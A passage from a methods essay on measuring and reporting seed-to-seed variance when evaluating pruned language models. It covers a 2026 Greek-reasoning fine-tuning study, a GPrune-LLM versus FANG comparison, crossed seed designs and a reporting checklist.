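Averages also hide occasional failures. If one run in five fails, the chance that none of three runs will fail is $0.8^3 = 51\%$, and the chance that none of 12 will is 7%. It takes 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Three successes out of three are compatible, at the 95% level, with a failure rate as high as 63%.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned several mixture-of-experts models to reason in Greek, without pruning, and spent weeks comparing training data and recipes from single runs. They then trained one configuration of a 36-billion-parameter Qwen model three times, changing only the seed, and got scores of 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or recipe they had measured, and they withdrew five conclusions.

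The low run looks more like a failure than like the tail of a normal distribution. It omitted the requested final line in 41% of its answers, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two runs, so part of the gap comes from how the model formats answers.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimate a standard deviation of 4.4 points, with a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7. They calculate that they would need about 11 seeds per recipe to confirm their largest single-run effect, 6.3 points, with 90% power, and about 40 to confirm a 3.2-point effect. They acknowledge that the estimate comes from one configuration of one model, so applying it to their other models is an assumption.

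They also point out that the error bar people usually quote measures only how much a score would change with a different sample of test questions, which they put at ±3.4 points for their benchmark. Retraining the model moved the score about twice as far on the same questions. Adding test questions shrinks the error bar but doesn't reduce the variation from retraining.

One accuracy effect, a 6.9-point difference linked to a second phase of training, held up because the estimate was based on 15 separately trained models. Models with different recipes served as replicates of each other, which got more out of a limited number of runs.

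### GPrune-LLM against FANG

A comparison from 2026 shows how much can hang on the choice of test. *GPrune-LLM* presents a method that removes whole neurons and attention heads from large models. It ranks neurons within groups that respond similarly to a change of calibration text. Its strongest competitor is FANG, which groups neurons by the kind of text they process. With half of LLaMA2-7B removed, the paper reports average accuracy on seven commonsense benchmarks for three seeds:

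| | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Mean | Reported ± | Std. dev. dividing by $n-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPrune-LLM (%) | 47.22 | 45.65 | 46.60 | 46.49 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| FANG (%) | 45.71 | 44.88 | 45.50 | 45.36 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Difference (points) | 1.51 | 0.77 | 1.10 | 1.13 | | 0.37 |

The reported ± matches a standard deviation computed by dividing the sum of squared deviations by $n$. The usual estimate divides by $n-1$, because deviations from the sample's own mean are too small on average. Dividing by $n$ makes the spread look 4% smaller with 12 seeds and 18% smaller with three.

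The ranges overlap slightly, since GPrune-LLM's worst run (45.65%) is below FANG's best (45.71%). An unpaired test that allows for unequal variances gives $p \approx 0.12$ and a 95% interval for the difference of −0.5 to 2.8 points. A paired test, which uses only the three differences in the bottom row, gives $p \approx 0.03$ and an interval of 0.2 to 2.0 points. Whether the difference is significant at the 5% level therefore depends on whether runs with the same seed number should be treated as pairs.

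Pairing runs by seed is valid if the shared seed gives both methods something in common. It does if the seed determines which calibration passages are chosen, because both methods use passages from the same Wikipedia dataset. If the seed only starts a random number generator that the two programs use for different steps, runs with the same seed number have no more in common than runs with different ones. *GPrune-LLM* does not say what the seed controls.

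The two methods' scores have a correlation of 0.99 across the seeds. But with only three pairs, chance alone gives a correlation at least that strong about one time in ten. The unpaired result is safer to quote until someone documents the pairing.

GPrune-LLM is probably better than FANG at this sparsity, since it outperformed FANG under all three seeds. If the spread estimates are about right, six or seven seeds per method would be enough to confirm a difference of 1.1 points.

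The comparisons at lower sparsity are much less certain. The paper reports one run for each, with seed 0, and GPrune-LLM's lead over FANG is 0.14 points with 20% of the model removed and 0.12 with 30% removed. If the spread across seeds were the same as at 50%, confirming a 0.14-point difference would take more than 300 seeds per method. The spread may well be smaller, but nobody has measured it at these sparsities.

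The averages also don't show that GPrune-LLM's lead at 30% removed depends on one benchmark. It is 3.4 points ahead of FANG on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, but FANG leads by about 0.4 points on average across the other six benchmarks.

To its credit, *GPrune-LLM* checks another arbitrary choice, the scoring rule. Five of the benchmarks have two versions of the accuracy score, and the main tables use whichever is higher. When the paper fixes one version per task, GPrune-LLM still leads, but its margin at 20% removed goes from 0.14 to 0.38 points, a change larger than the original margin.

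More seeds would not cover every source of variation either. An interval over seeds covers at most the variation from redrawing calibration text from the same source. In the paper, this redrawing hardly changes the importance ranking of neurons, with a median rank correlation of 0.98. Switching from Wikipedia to newspaper text lowers the correlation to 0.62.

### What to put after the ±

Suppose three runs have a mean of 62.2% and a standard deviation of 11.0. A paper could report them as 62 ± 9 (standard deviation dividing by $n$), ± 11 (dividing by $n-1$), ± 6 (standard error of the mean) or ± 27 (95% interval). Readers can't tell which of these a paper used unless it defines the ±.

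Under the conference checklist reprinted in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), authors should state which factors vary between runs, how they calculated the error bars, what they assumed, and whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error. They should also avoid symmetric bars that extend to impossible values.

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) is a good example. It states that every ± is a standard deviation across seeds, computed with $n$ in the denominator, gives the number of seeds for every condition, and labels the results of a two-seed experiment as descriptive only. Using $n$ is fine here because readers can convert the figure to the $n-1$ version.

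Definitions don't settle which summary to use, and the recommendations in the literature pull in different directions.

A mean with an interval is a good way to compare methods on average, but it describes an uneven set of scores poorly. With three seeds, the interval is also so wide that authors are tempted to report the standard error instead.

For experiments with few runs on many tasks, *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) recommends replacing the mean with the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the scores. It computes the confidence interval with a stratified bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws runs within each task, with replacement, and recalculates the interquartile mean. In tests on small groups of runs sampled from a pool of 200, the intervals were too narrow with three runs but worked well with about 10 or more.

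The interquartile mean is a doubtful choice for HANS because it discards the lowest quarter of scores. If researchers pooled scores across subcases, that quarter would include subcases that nearly every network gets wrong, such as passives. If they applied it to the 12 runs on one subcase, they would drop the three worst, which may be the failures a user most needs to know about. The median can also hide poor runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos' three runs have a median of 76.2%, although one scored 68.7%.

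The worst score is useful to anyone who will prune once and deploy the result, but it depends on the number of runs as much as the best score does. In the RoBERTa example, the expected worst score is 53% with three seeds and 44% with 12. A method will look less reliable if it is tested with more seeds, so worst scores are comparable only when each method has the same number of runs.

Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting the independent and covariance parts of the variance separately. With few seeds, the covariance part is as uncertain as the total variance, and it can't show whether the runs follow different rules. The split therefore adds to the other summaries but doesn't replace any of them.

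For up to about 20 runs, the simplest solution is to print or plot every score for every subcase. Readers can then see failures and clusters and compute whichever summary they prefer. Releasing each run's answer to each example also lets readers calculate the two variance parts and the rate at which runs disagree.

### Crossing the seeds

The ±7 points for 12 RoBERTa subnetworks applies only to that one fine-tuned RoBERTa. A crossed design also covers the fine-tuning seed, because researchers prune several fine-tuned models with the same set of pruning seeds at each sparsity. The accuracy of fine-tuned model $i$, pruned with seed $j$ to sparsity $k$, is then

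$$y_{ijk} = \mu_k + a_{ik} + b_{jk} + c_{ijk}$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the average at that sparsity, $a_{ik}$ is the shift due to the fine-tuned model, $b_{jk}$ is a shift that a pruning seed causes in every model, and $c_{ijk}$ is whatever is specific to the combination. If these shifts are uncorrelated, the average over $F$ models and $P$ pruning seeds has the variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{y}_k) = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{F} + \frac{\sigma_b^2}{P} + \frac{\sigma_c^2}{FP}$$

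where each $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one kind of shift at sparsity $k$. Extra pruning seeds do nothing to reduce the first term.

The shared shift $b$ makes most sense when the pruning seed determines the calibration text, because seed 3 then gives every model the same passages. In a mask search like Bhaskar and colleagues', the seed mainly sets random noise, and the same noise will probably push different models in unrelated directions, leaving $b$ close to zero.

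As a rough illustration, we can set $\sigma_a = 12$, $\sigma_b = 0$ and $\sigma_c = 11$. The value of $\sigma_a$ is the spread McCoy and colleagues found between unpruned copies of BERT on "if" clauses. Fine-tuning takes about 3 hours and pruning 1.5 hours.

| Fine-tuned models × pruning seeds | Subnetworks | GPU hours | Standard error of the average (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 12 | 12 | 21 | 12.4 |
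| 3 × 4 | 12 | 27 | 7.6 |
| 12 × 1 | 12 | 54 | 4.7 |
| 9 × 2 | 18 | 54 | 4.8 |

A researcher who tested 12 subnetworks of one model and ignored the fine-tuning seed would report a standard error of $11/\sqrt{12} = 3.2$ points. For a claim about models in general, the true standard error would be almost four times as large.

The last two designs cost the same and are almost equally precise, but only 9 × 2 can separate the two sources of variation. If $b$ is negligible, the average variance between subnetworks of the same model, $s_w^2$, estimates $\sigma_c^2$. The variance between the models' averages, $s_m^2$, contains both sources, which gives

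$$\hat\sigma_a^2 = s_m^2 - \frac{s_w^2}{P}$$

Repeating the 9 × 2 design at three sparsities would take roughly 108 GPU hours, about a seventh of what Bhaskar and colleagues estimate for their study. It would show how the average and both kinds of spread change with sparsity. Because every sparsity uses the same fine-tuned models, any advantage a model has at all three sparsities cancels out when comparing one sparsity with another.

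Dodge and colleagues trained unpruned models with every combination of 25 sets of initial weights and 25 data orders (15 of each for their largest dataset). They conclude that initial weights and data order contribute about equally to the variation in scores. Their figures also suggest that neither contributes much alone. On MRPC, the standard deviation of scores was 0.061 across all runs. It averaged 0.058 among runs with the same initial weights and 0.059 among runs with the same data order, so fixing either one removes at most about 10% of the variance.

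Most of the variation on MRPC thus came from particular combinations of the two seeds, often ones where training failed altogether. If pruning behaves similarly, varying one seed while fixing the other will give misleading estimates of both seeds' effects.

### When three runs are all there is

Three runs are most informative when each varies everything the conclusion should generalise over. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) found that data sampling, initial weights and the choice of training settings all affect results markedly. They report that varying more of these sources at once brought a low-compute estimate closer to the ideal one, which takes 51 times as much compute.

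The variance formula leads to the same recommendation. With the values above, the average over three pruning seeds on one fine-tuned model has a true standard error of 13.6 points, but the spread between the runs would give an estimate of 6.4. Three fine-tuned models with one pruning seed each reduce the true standard error to 9.4, and the spread between the runs estimates it correctly on average. This takes 13.5 GPU hours instead of 7.5, and the results can't show whether the fine-tuning seed or the pruning seed caused the variation. If the claim concerns only one released model, that model should be pruned with several seeds.

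It also helps to pair the runs by having both methods prune the same fine-tuned models with the same calibration passages. If the paired scores have a correlation of 0.5, detecting a 5-point difference takes 38 pairs instead of 76 unpaired runs of each method. Three pairs are too few to detect a difference that small, but they detect large differences more reliably than three unpaired runs of each method.

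Pooling runs from several methods can improve the estimate of the spread between runs. Four methods with three runs each, all at the same sparsity, give eight degrees of freedom for estimating a common standard deviation, while one method gives two. In the RoBERTa example, that narrows the interval for each method's mean from ±27 to about ±15 points. Pooling is only valid if the methods have similar spreads, and three runs per method are too few to verify this. Results from different sparsities shouldn't be pooled, because the spread can change with sparsity. GPT-2's spread on "if" clauses, for example, doubled between 40% and 60%.

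It may also be better to test fewer conditions with more runs each. Twelve runs can cover four sparsities three times each or two sparsities six times each, and only the second plan gives usable ranges. Three runs can establish only a very large effect, such as a method that loses 40 points on a subcase in every run. For anything smaller, a paper should list the three scores and leave out the significance test.

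### A reporting checklist

1. State what changed between runs (fine-tuning seed, pruning seed, calibration sample, sampled answers) and what stayed fixed.
2. Give the number of runs for every condition, including the runs that failed, and say how you defined failure.
3. State the sparsity and what it counts: heads, encoder weights or all weights.
4. Report the full model and the pruned models on the same ID and OOD tests.
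5. Score each subcase separately, and give the accuracy of guessing and of always choosing the same label.
6. List or plot every run. If you add a ±, say whether it is a standard deviation, a standard error or a 95% interval, and whether you divided by $n$ or $n-1$.
7. Say which data you used to choose checkpoints, thresholds and settings, and keep some OOD subcases out of that choice.
8. If you report the best or worst run, give the number of runs next to it and report the average as well.
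9. When comparing methods, give an interval for the difference. Use a paired test only if you can say what the pairs share.
10. Before calling a small spread stability, check that the runs haven't all failed in the same way.
11. Release the masks and each run's answer to every test example.
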